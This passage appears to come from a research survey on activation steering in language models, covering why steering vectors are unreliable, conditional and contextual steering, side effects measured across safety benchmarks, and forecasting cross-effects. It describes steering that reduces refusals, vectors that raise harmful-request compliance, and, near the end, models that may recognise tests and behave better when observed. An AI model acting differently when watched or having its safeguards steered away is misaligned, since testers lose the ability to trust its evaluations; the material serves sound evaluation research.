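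Part of the variation comes from the answer format. Tan and colleagues found that a vector often worked better when the target answer was labelled "A" rather than "B", or the reverse, depending on the dataset. Whether the answer was "Yes" or "No" also mattered. They had already balanced the labels in the contrast sets, but that doesn't make a vector equally effective for each label.

Another possible cause is that the behaviour has no single direction. Suppose that two thirds of the pairs in a contrast set differ by (1, 0) and one third by (−1, 0). The difference of means is (0.33, 0), which points the wrong way for a third of the pairs. Braun and colleagues measured this agreement as the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the steering vector. They also measured how well the two groups separate along the vector:

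d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²)),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each group's positions along it. Datasets with more agreement and better separation had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

Braun (2026) concludes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that one linear direction is often too simple to capture how a model represents a behaviour. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found the link between separation and steerability in several model families, even after controlling for major confounders. But these are correlations, and badly written examples could also produce overlapping groups. Datasets that were easier to steer in one of Tan's two models tended to be easier to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. This could be because both models represent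 the same behaviours poorly, or because some of the datasets are poor.

### Changing the words around the question

People usually apply a steering vector to prompts unlike those in its contrast set. Tan and colleagues tested how well vectors transfer to different prompts by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets that were easy to steer mostly remained so, with rank correlations of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, but the vectors were less effective on average. The vectors also tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the added instructions. This is inconvenient because people often steer a model to get behaviour it doesn't normally show.

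Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, chose one strength for each steering method and kept it while they changed the prompts. They added role descriptions, reworded the template, or encoded the text in Base64, which replaces ordinary text with a string of letters, digits and symbols. The table shows the average probability of the target answer with difference-of-means steering:

| Target and model | Original prompts | Added role | Changed template | Base64 |
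|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Llama 7B | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Hallucination, Gemma 7B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Refusal, Llama 13B | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Refusal, Qwen 7B | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

The Base64 results look worst but may be the least informative about steering. They are close to 0.5, the score expected from guessing between two answers, so the models may have failed to decode the question. The role results are also ambiguous, because Ding and colleagues compare steered scores before and after the rewording without subtracting its effect on an unsteered model. A role description that makes a model more cautious would raise its refusal score with or without steering. Tan's slopes avoid this problem because they are measured across different steering strengths on the same prompt.

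Ding and colleagues conclude that steering effects depend on the prompt and don't reflect a stable direction of control. In one of their cases, steering still shifted the activations consistently when the prompts changed, but did not reliably change the model's behaviour. Later layers can evidently respond differently to similar shifts.

### Steering only when a condition holds

*IDEEA* (2026) is the closest counterpart in language models to a local direction for faces. It sorts the activations on each side of a contrast set into clusters, matches the clusters one to one, and computes a direction for each matched pair. During generation, one version of the method finds the cluster nearest to the current activation and uses its direction. This adapts the direction to the input, but it doesn't project out a protected behaviour, the step that helped most with faces. Local projection therefore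 remains an analogy from image editing, although researchers have clearly shown that language models have the variation between inputs that motivates it.

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, keep a global direction but apply it only to some inputs. They compute a *condition vector* c that detects a class of prompts, in addition to the steering vector v that changes the behaviour:

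h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) αv.

Here proj_c h is the projection of the activation onto c, and sim is cosine similarity. Together they give the cosine similarity between h and c without its sign. The function f is 1 if this exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, though in some layers the comparison runs the other way. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute v from instructions followed by the opening of a refusal or of a compliant answer. Lee and colleagues combined 100 instructions with 100 pairs of openings.
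2. Compute c from the two classes of prompts. They used 4,050 harmful prompts from 45 categories and as many harmless ones.
3. Search for the layer, threshold and direction of comparison that best separate the two classes.
4. Check the condition as the model runs. Once it holds, add v in every later pass.

With the refusal vector alone, a small Qwen model refused to name two countries that use the euro. With the condition added, it tried to answer, although it listed the European Union as a country. It still refused to write a story glorifying suicide. A user can also combine conditions, for example to refuse a prompt that concerns either hate speech or adult content.

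If the condition never holds, v is never added, so there are no side effects. If it does hold, the side effects are the same as without the condition. The condition vector is used to detect which prompts to steer, so if it misclassifies a harmless prompt, v is added at full strength.

### Setting the strength from the context

Instead of switching steering on or off, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, calculate a new strength at every layer and token:

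h′ = h + (c·h + b)d.

The direction d is fixed, but the strength c·h + b depends on the activation h. If c is zero, this is ordinary steering with strength b. The training data pairs prompts that don't mention the target with answers that show it. Training adjusts only c and b, so that the steered model predicts those answers. Ten pairs were enough for the main experiments.

The strength can even change sign within one answer. In one test, models had to return a document in three versions, the first steered towards negative sentiment, the second towards positive, and the third an exact copy. No fixed strength could do this, but the contextual method did it with a single direction per layer.

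Across 11 separate tasks, contextual strength also gave higher average accuracy than fixed strength when used with difference-of-means directions. Accuracy rose from 69.0% to 82.2% in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and from 74.6% to 87.2% in a Llama model with 70 billion. Contextual strength helped most with complex targets such as step-by-step reasoning, and hardly at all with positive sentiment.

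However, the method can create a new response to particular inputs as well as scale an existing one, because adding (c·h)d amounts to a small change in the layer's weights. In the Qwen model, it reached an average accuracy of 72.4% even with a random direction, compared with 32.0% for the same direction at a fixed strength. Success with this method therefore doesn't prove that d represents the target.

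To measure interference, Hsu and colleagues steered each model towards one task and tested it on all 11. Their averages include the target task itself, so a large gain there can conceal losses elsewhere. Leaving it out gives these average changes in accuracy on the other ten tasks, in percentage points:

| Target | Strength | Qwen 7B | Llama 70B | Llama 8B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step mathematics | Fixed | −1.4 | −15.7 | −11.8 | −2.6 |
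| | Contextual | +1.4 | −6.5 | −6.2 | +0.3 |
| Refusing unsafe requests | Fixed | −4.3 | −12.8 | −18.0 | −2.3 |
| | Contextual | −15.5 | −37.9 | −12.8 | −5.6 |
| Answering harmful requests | Fixed | −16.0 | −2.7 | −4.2 | −8.1 |
| | Contextual | −9.5 | −22.4 | −27.7 | −7.6 |

Contextual strength caused less interference when the target was mathematics, but more in three of the four models when the target was refusal. The results were split when the target was answering harmful requests. Some of the losses are part of the intended change, since a model steered to answer harmful requests will do worse on a test of refusing them.

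These averages also let gains cancel losses. Steering the smallest Llama model towards mathematics raised its score on the sentiment task by 59 points, which is a side effect even though it is an improvement. The average change on the other nine tasks is −6.2 points with contextual strength and −2.4 with fixed strength, which reverses the ranking.

The worst individual losses came when Hsu and colleagues used contextual strength to steer the 70-billion-parameter model towards refusal. It lost 88 points on a test of general knowledge and 85 on translation, probably because all ten training pairs called for the target behaviour, so the method had no examples from which to learn to keep the strength near zero on unrelated prompts. Lee's condition vector comes from both examples that call for the behaviour and examples that don't.

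### Mapping one distribution onto another

A difference of means moves every activation by the same amount, even if the activations with the target are less spread out than those without it. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, match the spread as well as the average. Their method, Activation Transport, treats each number in an activation separately. It sorts that number's values in the two groups, pairs the smallest with the smallest and so on, and fits a straight line:

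T(a) = ωa + β, with ω = Σãᵢb̃ᵢ / Σãᵢ² and β = m_b − ωm_a.

Here ãᵢ and b̃ᵢ are the sorted values without and with the target, after subtracting the group averages m_a and m_b. For example, suppose the values are 0, 1 and 2 without the target and 4, 4.5 and 5 with it. Then ω is 0.5 and β is 4:

| Original value | Adding the difference of means (3.5) | Activation Transport |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 4 |
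| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 5 |

Adding the difference of means overshoots at both ends, whereas the fitted line moves the lowest value by 4 and the highest by only 3. When ω is 1, the two methods are the same. The steered value is (1 − λ)a + λT(a), so a strength λ of 0 changes nothing and a strength of 1 applies the full map. The maps are fitted in layer order, so that each one accounts for the changes made by earlier ones. When a behaviour is being removed, values outside the range seen in the contrast set are left unchanged.

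For language models, matching the spread as well, as the full map does, added little to a plain shift fitted in the same way. In a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, the full map reduced toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.56%, and the shift reduced them to 0.54%. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 53.1% to 51.3% with the map and to 51.6% with the shift. On a test of truthfulness, the map scored higher than the shift by about one point in Gemma and a third of a point in a Llama model.

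The clearer benefit of the map was that its best strength was predictable. When Rodríguez and colleagues made Gemma write about topics such as football or clouds, the map worked best at a strength of about 1, where 87% of texts mentioned the topic, while the shift needed a strength of about 2.5.

They then applied the same procedure to two image generators, SDXL and FLUX, using prompts with and without a style description. Full strength again worked best. In SDXL, it raised the share of pictures in the requested style from about 12% to 95%, while the pictures kept about 80% of their similarity to the original prompt. A rival method, which adds a vector from a classifier, needed strengths between 1 and 8 depending on the model and task.

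This is direct evidence that one steering procedure, with the same scale for strength, can work on both text and images. It is weaker evidence about whether the lessons from GANs and VAEs carry over, because SDXL and FLUX are diffusion models, and the method changes activations inside them rather than a latent code from which they generate the image. The tests also didn't measure specific side effects, such as glasses appearing when a face is made older. Similarity to the prompt is a coarse measure, and some of the lost similarity may come from the requested style itself.

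Matching distributions doesn't remove confounding in the contrast set either. Because the map transforms each number separately, it can match every number's distribution and still produce combinations the model would rarely compute by itself.

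## How much do language models change outside the steered behaviour?

Most of the experiments so far looked for one or two side effects that the researchers already suspected. To estimate how much steering changes overall, someone has to test the same steered model on many behaviours. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, did this with 18 datasets, which they group into nine perspectives on safety:

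| Perspective | What the tests measure |
|---|---|
| Refusal | Whether the model declines harmful requests |
| Explicit bias | Whether it agrees with toxic statements about groups of people |
| Implicit bias | Whether it relies on stereotypes to answer questions |
| Intrinsic hallucination | Whether its answers conflict with a text in the prompt |
| Extrinsic hallucination | Whether it makes up facts that no source supports |
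| Social behaviours | Sycophancy, favouring certain brands, describing itself as human, prolonging conversations |
| Reasoning | Simple and expert-level questions, and questions about long documents |
| Epistemic integrity | Belief in common misconceptions, and paraphrases that change the meaning |
| Normative judgement | Everyday moral dilemmas, and agreement with left-leaning or right-leaning opinions |

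The experiments covered a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, a Qwen model with 7 billion and a Llama model with 8 billion. The steering aimed to reduce refusals (to test how robust the safeguards are), each kind of hallucination and each kind of bias. After each edit, the model was also tested on all the other perspectives.

Three of their five steering methods compute a direction as a difference of means, and the other two use a principal component. Some add the direction to the activations, while others remove the part of the activations that lies along it. For each combination of model, method and target, they tried many layers and, if the method has a strength parameter, several strengths. They kept the settings that worked best on a separate set of prompts.

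### Scoring the target and everything else

Let y be a model's score on a test before steering, from 0 to 1, and y′ its score afterwards. The two measures are

effectiveness = average of (y′ − y) / (1 − y) over the tests of the target,

entanglement = √[average of (y′ − y)² over the tests of all other perspectives].

Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves. A rise from 0.80 to 0.85 closes a quarter of the gap to a perfect score, so its effectiveness is 0.25. A rise from 0.20 to 0.25 has an effectiveness of only 0.06.

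Entanglement uses the raw changes. Suppose steering lowers the score on one of four other tests by 8 points, raises another by 4 and leaves two unchanged. The average of the squares is (64 + 16 + 0 + 0)/4 = 20, so the entanglement is √20, or about 4.5 points. The plain average of the changes would be −1 point, because gains and losses partly cancel. Squaring prevents this and gives large changes more weight, so one change of 8 points counts as much as four changes of 4.

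Because squaring hides whether a change was for the better, Siu and colleagues also split the sum:

entanglement² = harm² + benefit².

In the example, harm² is 64/4 = 16 and benefit² is 16/4 = 4, so harmful changes account for 80% of the total.

Entanglement doesn't hold the change in the target constant, unlike Attribute Dependency, the corresponding measure for images. A method can therefore get a low entanglement score simply by having little effect. Dividing effectiveness by entanglement corrects for this, but the ratio favours targets where the model already scores high. A gain of 2 points counts as an effectiveness of 20% if the model started at 90%, but only 4% if it started at 50%. Some of the best ratios, above 7, come from steering against bias, where the models already scored well and effectiveness never reached 20%.

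### Where the changes appeared

These are the average entanglement figures in points, leaving out the political test because neither direction counts as harmful:

| Affected perspective | Target: fewer refusals | Target: fewer hallucinations | Target: less bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
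| Hallucination | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
| Refusal | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Individual results were sometimes far worse than these averages. Social behaviours deteriorated by up to 76%, and moral judgement by up to 26% when the target was fewer refusals. The figures for social behaviours are rough, because each test has only about 110 prompts and a language model marks the answers, agreeing only moderately well with human markers. Siu and colleagues advise reading these results as trends.

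Of 990 changes outside the target, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. Harmful changes made up 84.3% of the sum of squared changes, so they must have been larger on average. They also outweighed beneficial ones in every row of the table where the target was fewer hallucinations or less bias, so the imbalance isn't only due to one of the targets being undesirable itself.

Steering barely changed reasoning scores, but the tests cover a narrow kind of reasoning. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a single token, so they could not work through a problem in writing. The model that Jayabahu and Adeleke steered did work through problems in writing, and its accuracy fell. On the long documents, no score changed by more than 6.1 points. But the Llama model got only 26% of those questions right without steering, about what guessing among four options would give,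 so its score had little room to fall.

Steering against intrinsic hallucination made Gemma agree more with left-leaning opinions and Llama more with right-leaning ones. Across all the hallucination steering, the shifts ranged from 28% to the left to 25% to the right, relative to the same model without steering. The steered Llama model gave no valid choice 67% of the time and Gemma 35%, so the researchers compared the probabilities of the two options instead. The shifts therefore don't describe what a user would read.

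Two vectors for the same target can also have different side effects. When the target was extrinsic hallucination in Llama, a principal-component method also reduced intrinsic hallucination, while a difference-of-means method increased it. Steering towards better moral judgement raised Llama's score by up to 21.2% but hardly changed Qwen's. Two of the methods also made Llama more biased.

Siu and colleagues describe these patterns without claiming a mechanism. They mention that models may store many concepts in overlapping directions, but did not test this. The side effects depend on the combination of model, method and target, so a clean result in one model is weak evidence about another. Results carried over better within a model family. In all three sizes of Qwen they tried, social behaviours were the most sensitive to refusal steering.

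### Limiting the damage

The results in the table come from edits that leave ordinary answers almost unchanged. To select them, the researchers compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering on everyday instructions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) log[p(t)/q(t)],

where p and q are the two sets of probabilities and t runs over the possible tokens. It is zero when they are identical. They rejected any setting whose average divergence exceeded 0.1. If only two tokens were plausible, a shift from 90:10 to 70:30 would be slightly too much.

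Removing this limit made steering more effective against refusals and hallucinations, but often more than doubled the entanglement. For one combination of model, method and target, no setting met the limit. The limit also applies only to the next token on everyday instructions, so changes on moral or political questions could be larger.

Siu and colleagues also tried dropping the limit and steering only when a prompt's activations met a condition, as Lee and colleagues had done. This was usually the most effective of the three settings for hallucination and added only a little entanglement. It did worse for bias, because the bias questions resembled ordinary instructions and the condition triggered steering too often. Conditional steering also still had side effects on other behaviours, such as making Llama much more explicitly biased and worse at moral judgement when used against intrinsic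 hallucination.

### Concise answers sound less expert

An ordinary instruction can have side effects too. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 12 common style instructions, such as "concise", "friendly" and "expert", from a survey of 127 papers on conversational agents. They had three models answer the same messages with and without each instruction. Another language model judged which reply showed a given quality more strongly, so a win rate of 50% means the instruction had no effect on that quality.

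Concise replies won only 25.6% of comparisons on expertise and 23.2% on helpfulness. Length probably explains part of this, since a short reply has less room to display knowledge. Replies written to be "efficient" were also usually shorter than neutral ones but lost less often, winning 37.8% on expertise and 33.8% on helpfulness. The expertise judgements measure how expert a reply seems, not whether it is correct.

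Cho and colleagues then tried to restore the lost quality by adding a steering vector for it while keeping the original instruction. These are win rates against neutral replies for five pairs, each tested in one model:

| Instruction | Lost quality | Instructed quality, before and after steering | Lost quality, before and after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Expert | 81% → 37% | 28% → 66% |
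| Efficient | Helpful | 53% → 32% | 29% → 94% |
| Curious | Empathetic | 82% → 94% | 44% → 82% |
| Engaging | Impartial | 98% → 95% | 30% → 47% |
| Polite | Efficient | 70% → 96% | 44% → 46% |

Adding the expertise vector restored expertise but left the replies less concise than those written with no style instruction. Curiosity and empathy, by contrast, rose together. A second vector can therefore repair a side effect in some pairs, but in others it cancels the intended change.

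SteeringSafety compares steered models with unsteered ones, so some of the changes it records may accompany the target behaviour whatever method produces it. Prompting the same model to produce that behaviour would help to separate these changes from those specific to the steering vector.

### A small average loss in moral steering

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, steered how strongly a Llama model with 8 billion parameters reacts to the circumstances of a moral dilemma. They wrote variants of each dilemma that stress the consequences, describe the suffering vividly or replace a stranger with a relative. Their steering vector is a weighted average,

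s = Σ wᵢuᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where uᵢ is the activation for a variant minus the activation for the original dilemma. The weight wᵢ is the amount by which the variant raised the probability of breaking a moral rule, or zero if it did not raise it. After adding the vector, they restored each activation to its original length.

They then tested general knowledge, sentence completion and moral judgement, and report losses of 1 to 3 points. But the average for moral judgement conceals larger changes. These are accuracies in per cent with the vector for emotional descriptions:

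| Moral test | Strength −5 | No steering | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 58.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |
| Utilitarianism | 68.9 | 70.1 | 61.2 |
| Virtue | 86.6 | 86.8 | 78.3 |
| Deontology | 49.7 | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| Justice | 50.1 | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| Average | 62.8 | 65.5 | 62.2 |

Muting the model's reaction to emotion lowered its common sense score by 12 points, while amplifying that reaction lowered its utilitarianism and virtue scores by about 9 points each. The deontology and justice scores did not change, but they were close to chance for two-answer questions, so including them mainly makes the average drop look smaller.

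The loss in common-sense performance is also large relative to the intended effect. Each unit of strength changed the probability of the rule-breaking choice by 2.6 percentage points on average, or about 13 points at a strength of −5.

### Separating the safety cost from the target effect

Steering towards an apparently unrelated behaviour can also make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, argue that most of this cost comes from one removable part of the steering vector. They project a single direction r out of the vector, as Shen and colleagues did for faces. But instead of taking r from a classifier or a contrast set, they learn it from its effect on the model's output. They look for the r that best preserves refusals of harmful requests under two conditions: the output on prompts about the target must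 stay close to that of the original steered model, and refusals of harmless requests must not increase. In symbols, they minimise

L(safety) + λ₁[L(target) − ε₁] + λ₂[L(false refusals) − ε₂],

where each L measures a loss and each ε is the amount they tolerate. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ grow while a condition is violated and shrink once it holds.

They tested vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness in three models. The first four rows give the average share of harmful requests that succeeded:

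| | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |
| Target effect kept with the learned direction removed | 104.9% | 87.6% | 112.6% |

Removing the learned direction worked much better than removing a direction already known to control refusals, and it preserved most or all of the target effect. Positive steering in the larger Qwen model kept the least, about 75% of the effect. On borderline harmless requests, the false refusal rate was at most 3.2 points higher than the unsteered model's.

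The two conditions were essential. When Li and Kasneci dropped both for the corrigibility vector in Llama, false refusals rose by 50 points and the model scored lower on corrigibility than it did without steering. Removing more directions didn't help. In the smaller Qwen model, removing two directions instead of one reduced the power-seeking effect by more than half.

These results are good evidence that the safety cost is largely separable from the target effect. But a safer vector can still have side effects. Compared with no steering, the original vector in the smaller Qwen model raised the success rate of harmful requests by 10.5 points, and the repaired one lowered it by 8.8 points. So entanglement, which ignores the direction of a change, would hardly improve. In the other two models, the repaired vectors stayed within 1.5 points of the unsteered average.

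### Steering as a measuring tool

Side effects are a particular problem when researchers steer a model to find out something about it. Sauter and Schirmer point out that a model may recognise a test and give answers that look better aligned than its usual ones. A tester could try to prevent this by steering the model away from recognising tests and checking whether it then misbehaves more often. But

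observed change = effect of reduced test awareness + side effects of the vector.

Suppose a steering vector raises a model's rate of misbehaviour from 2% to 12%. The model may have been behaving well because it recognised the test, or the vector may have directly weakened its good behaviour. SteeringSafety found average side effects of more than 10 points on social behaviours and normative judgement in a Llama model, so a vector could cause a change of this size even if the model had no hidden tendency to misbehave.

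The error can go in either direction. When Li and Kasneci steered against their three behaviours, one of which was self-awareness, the Qwen models mostly complied with fewer harmful requests and the Llama model mostly with more. In a test for hidden misbehaviour, a similar side effect could therefore conceal the misbehaviour in one model and exaggerate it in another. Finding no change would be inconclusive, since two opposite effects may have cancelled.

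Steering with random vectors of the same length can show whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. Vectors for other concepts, built from similar contrast sets, are a stricter control for the same reason as in Xu and Sun's competing-target test.

A tester can also apply the vector to prompts that the model already treats as ordinary use. If misbehaviour rises by 10 points on recognisable tests and by 6 points on these prompts, test awareness can explain only about 4 points of the 10-point rise. This assumes the side effect is the same size on both kinds of prompt, which is uncertain because steering effects vary a lot between prompts.

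The tester must also check that the vector reduced test awareness. A probe that uses the same direction can't confirm this, because subtracting the direction automatically lowers the probe's score. Fewer remarks about being tested are also weak evidence, because the model may recognise the test without mentioning it. A better check is to add obvious signs of a test to some prompts and see whether they still change the steered model's behaviour. As an independent comparison, the tester can remove such signs from the prompts without steering. If misbehaviour rises about as much as it did with steering, a side effect of the vector is a less likely explanation.

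## Can side effects be forecast before a model is steered?

Testers usually find side effects by steering a model and measuring what else has changed. With a forecast, they could decide which behaviours to check, or which vectors to reject, before generating any steered text. In August 2026 Ong and colleagues published a forecast of this kind, after measuring the side effects it was supposed to predict.

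### Measuring every behaviour against every other

Siu and colleagues tested many behaviours but steered towards only a few, so their results rarely show what happens when the steered behaviour and the affected one swap places. Ong and colleagues wanted both directions for as many pairs as possible. They listed 67 behaviours from areas such as coding, tutoring, customer support and safety, and steered two Gemma models with 4 and 12 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 7 billion. They measured each effect in five steps:

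1. Compute a difference of means for behaviour i, scale it to length 1 and call it vᵢ. Add it at one middle layer and at every token position. The strength α is a fraction of the average activation length at that layer.
2. Find the widest range of strengths, from negative to positive, that leaves the text intact. A strength is too high if it makes the text repetitive or raises its perplexity by more than 20%.
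3. Generate four answers to each of 96 prompts at five evenly spaced strengths within this range. The prompts come from six sets, because some behaviours need an occasion. Empathy, for example, hardly shows unless the user is upset.
4. Have a larger language model, Gemma-4-31B, judge every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The score is the average rating, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If it gives 60% to a 2 and 40% to a 3, the score is 2.4.
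5. For each prompt, fit a straight line to the scores for behaviour j at the different strengths, and average the slopes over the prompts.

The average slope Mᵢⱼ is one entry of the *cross-effect matrix*. Row i lists what steering behaviour i does to everything else, and column j lists what every vector does to behaviour j. To express an effect in points, they multiply the slope by the width of the range:

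Δᵢⱼ = wᵢMᵢⱼ.

For example, a slope of 5 over a range from −0.02 to 0.02 gives a change of 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 points.

Some vectors did not reliably change the behaviour they were meant to change. This left 52 steerable behaviours in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen, though other vectors could still affect all 67. Each matrix required about 128,000 answers.

With so many entries, some will look significant by chance. Each Gemma matrix has 52 × 66 = 3,432 possible side effects, and an ordinary 5% threshold would let through about 172 of them even if steering had no side effects at all. Ong and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the p-values and accepts the k smallest, where k is the largest number for which

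p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 × k / 3,432.

This aims to keep no more than about 5% of accepted findings false. In the smaller Gemma model, 1,124 effects passed, which corresponds to a cut-off of about 0.016 instead of 0.05.

### Many effects, few patterns

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs passed this test, which amounts to 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, although this control covered very few cases. Matrices built from two separate halves of the prompts ranked the effects similarly, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.86.

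Some vectors had far fewer side effects than others. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent affected nine. The largest side effect in that model came from a vector for explaining policies clearly, which raised initiative by 1.09 points. A vector for minimal answers lowered the use of examples by 0.92 points.

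Much of the matrix follows a single pattern, in which each effect is roughly a product of two numbers:

Mᵢⱼ ≈ aᵢbⱼ.

Here aᵢ is how much more elaborate answers become when behaviour i is steered, and bⱼ is how strongly behaviour j rises with elaboration. Initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching rise together as brevity falls, or fall together as brevity rises. This pattern explains about 64% of the variance in all three models. Cho and colleagues found that concise replies lose expertise, which looks like an example of this pattern.

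The pattern isn't just a result of the judge scoring longer answers differently. Ong and colleagues estimated how scores vary with length in unsteered answers, subtracted that relation from the steered scores and rebuilt the matrix. The pattern then explained 71% to 76% of the variance. It doesn't come from the choice of behaviours either, since the leading pattern in the scores of unsteered answers explains only 9% to 10%.

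Still, the pattern predicts individual side effects poorly. Removing it leaves most of the effect intact for 43% to 50% of the significant ones. On four core safety behaviours, the pattern accounts for about 60% of the squared effects in Qwen but a little over 40% in the Gemma models. A tester who knew only that a vector makes answers longer would miss much of its effect on safety.

### When A raises B but B lowers A

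In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness makes answers disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes them less thorough. Perhaps a thorough answer includes what is uncertain, while an answer that dwells on uncertainty covers less of the topic, but the study doesn't test this.

Among pairs with a significant effect in both directions, 18% to 26% have opposite signs (39, 95 and 53 pairs in the three models). When Ong and colleagues randomly split the prompts into halves, both halves reproduced both signs at least 95% of the time.

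Cosine similarity can't predict the side effects of two steering directions on each other when those effects differ, because it is the same in either order. Suppose steering A changes B by +0.3 and steering B changes A by −0.2. Any symmetric measure gives the same prediction for both, so it gets at least one sign wrong. Fitting a line from cosine similarity to measured effects doesn't help, since equal inputs still give equal outputs.

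To measure how much cosine similarity explains, they fitted such a line leaving out one behaviour at a time, and then predicted the effects involving that behaviour. Plain cosine similarity explained 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance in the three models, and the best of five variants explained at most 23%. The best variant for the Gemma models was a "whitened" cosine, which first rescales the directions to allow for how ordinary activations vary, but for Qwen it was the plain cosine, so someone would need the matrix to know which to use.

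The opposite signs can't be the only reason for this failure, since in at least 74% of the pairs where each member affects the other, the two effects have the same sign. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) found that cosine similarity is also a poor guide to the size of side effects. Raj tested seven behaviours on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, always using a steering vector 20% as long as a typical activation. Across 1,176 measurements at seven depths, the rank correlation between cosine similarity and side effect was 0.29. Between their absolute values it was 0.04, so directions that overlapped more did not have noticeably larger effects on each other.

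*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a speech model. It computed emotion directions separately from two halves of its speakers. The two "angry" directions had a cosine similarity of 0.65, only 0.05 higher than the similarity between "angry" and "surprised". For "sad", the margin was 0.58. These margins separated the emotions that steering could reach from those it could not. Cosine similarity may therefore help identify near-duplicate directions, even if it is of little use for directions that overlap moderately.

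Psychological theories of similarity can have the same problem. *Steering Geometry* (2026) measures how steering towards each of 20 human values affects the others, and compares the results with Schwartz's theory, which arranges values on a circle. On this theory, steering towards a value should raise its neighbours and lower the values opposite it. But distance on a circle is also symmetric, so it can't predict cases where steering towards one value raises a second, while steering towards the second lowers the first.

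Asymmetry also occurs outside steering. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) found it between tasks in language models' fine-tuning data. For one pair, the two tasks' effects on each other differed by 5 to 8 percentage points in all three test conditions.

Cosine similarity's failure to predict side effects matters most for safety checks. Some researchers compare a new steering vector with the refusal direction and treat a low similarity as reassuring. In Ong's matrices, vectors more similar to the refusal direction did not raise refusals more. The correlations were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11, and the data rule out anything above about 0.19. A vector almost perpendicular to the refusal direction may still change how often the model refuses.

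### From a steering vector to a forecast

Ong and colleagues replace the comparison of two steering vectors with a comparison between a steering vector and a reader. They also estimate what the layers in between do to the vector. Everything comes from 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model:

1. Record the activations at the layer where steering would happen and at a layer four or five further on.
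2. For each behaviour j, train a reader rⱼ that predicts the judge's score from the later activation.
3. Learn a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one.
4. Multiply the steering vector by W to estimate how it will look at the later layer, and take the dot product with the reader:

forecast for i on j = ⟨Wvᵢ, rⱼ⟩.

They learn W by ridge regression, which minimises

Σ‖h_late − Wh_early‖² + λ‖W‖².

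The first term is the prediction error. The second keeps the entries of W small so that W doesn't fit noise in the sample.

A two-dimensional example shows what W contributes. Let the steering vector be (1, 0.2) and let the reader for honesty be (0, 1), so that it looks only at the second number. Comparing the two directly predicts a rise of 0.2. But suppose the layers in between subtract half of the first number from the second. Then

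W = [1 0; −0.5 1] and Wv = (1, −0.3),

and the forecast is a fall of 0.3.

The forecast effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j can also differ in sign from the effect of steering j on i, because the second forecast, ⟨Wvⱼ, rᵢ⟩, uses a different steering vector and a different reader. The method can forecast effects on behaviours that nobody has managed to steer, since an affected behaviour needs only a reader.

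W may not apply to a steered model, because it describes how activations vary together in ordinary text, and a steering vector may push them to values that never occur in ordinary text. Ong and colleagues tested how much this matters by steering the model and giving the readers the real shift in activations instead of Wv. The results were only modestly better in one model and no better in the other two, so W is apparently not the weak point.

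### How accurate is it?

To score a forecast, they ranked the affected behaviours from the largest predicted rise to the largest predicted fall, and compared this ranking with the measured one. The table gives the average rank correlation for steered behaviours whose side effects the method had not seen:

| Prediction based on | Gemma 4B | Gemma 12B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the behaviours' written descriptions | 0.074 | 0.086 | 0.103 |
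| Cosine similarity | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Whitened cosine similarity | 0.244 | 0.274 | 0.248 |
| Steering vector and reader, without W | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
| Full forecast, with W | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| *Needs steering:* affected behaviour's average over other vectors | 0.262 | 0.191 | 0.150 |
| *Needs steering:* real activation shift and reader | 0.327 | 0.447 | 0.343 |
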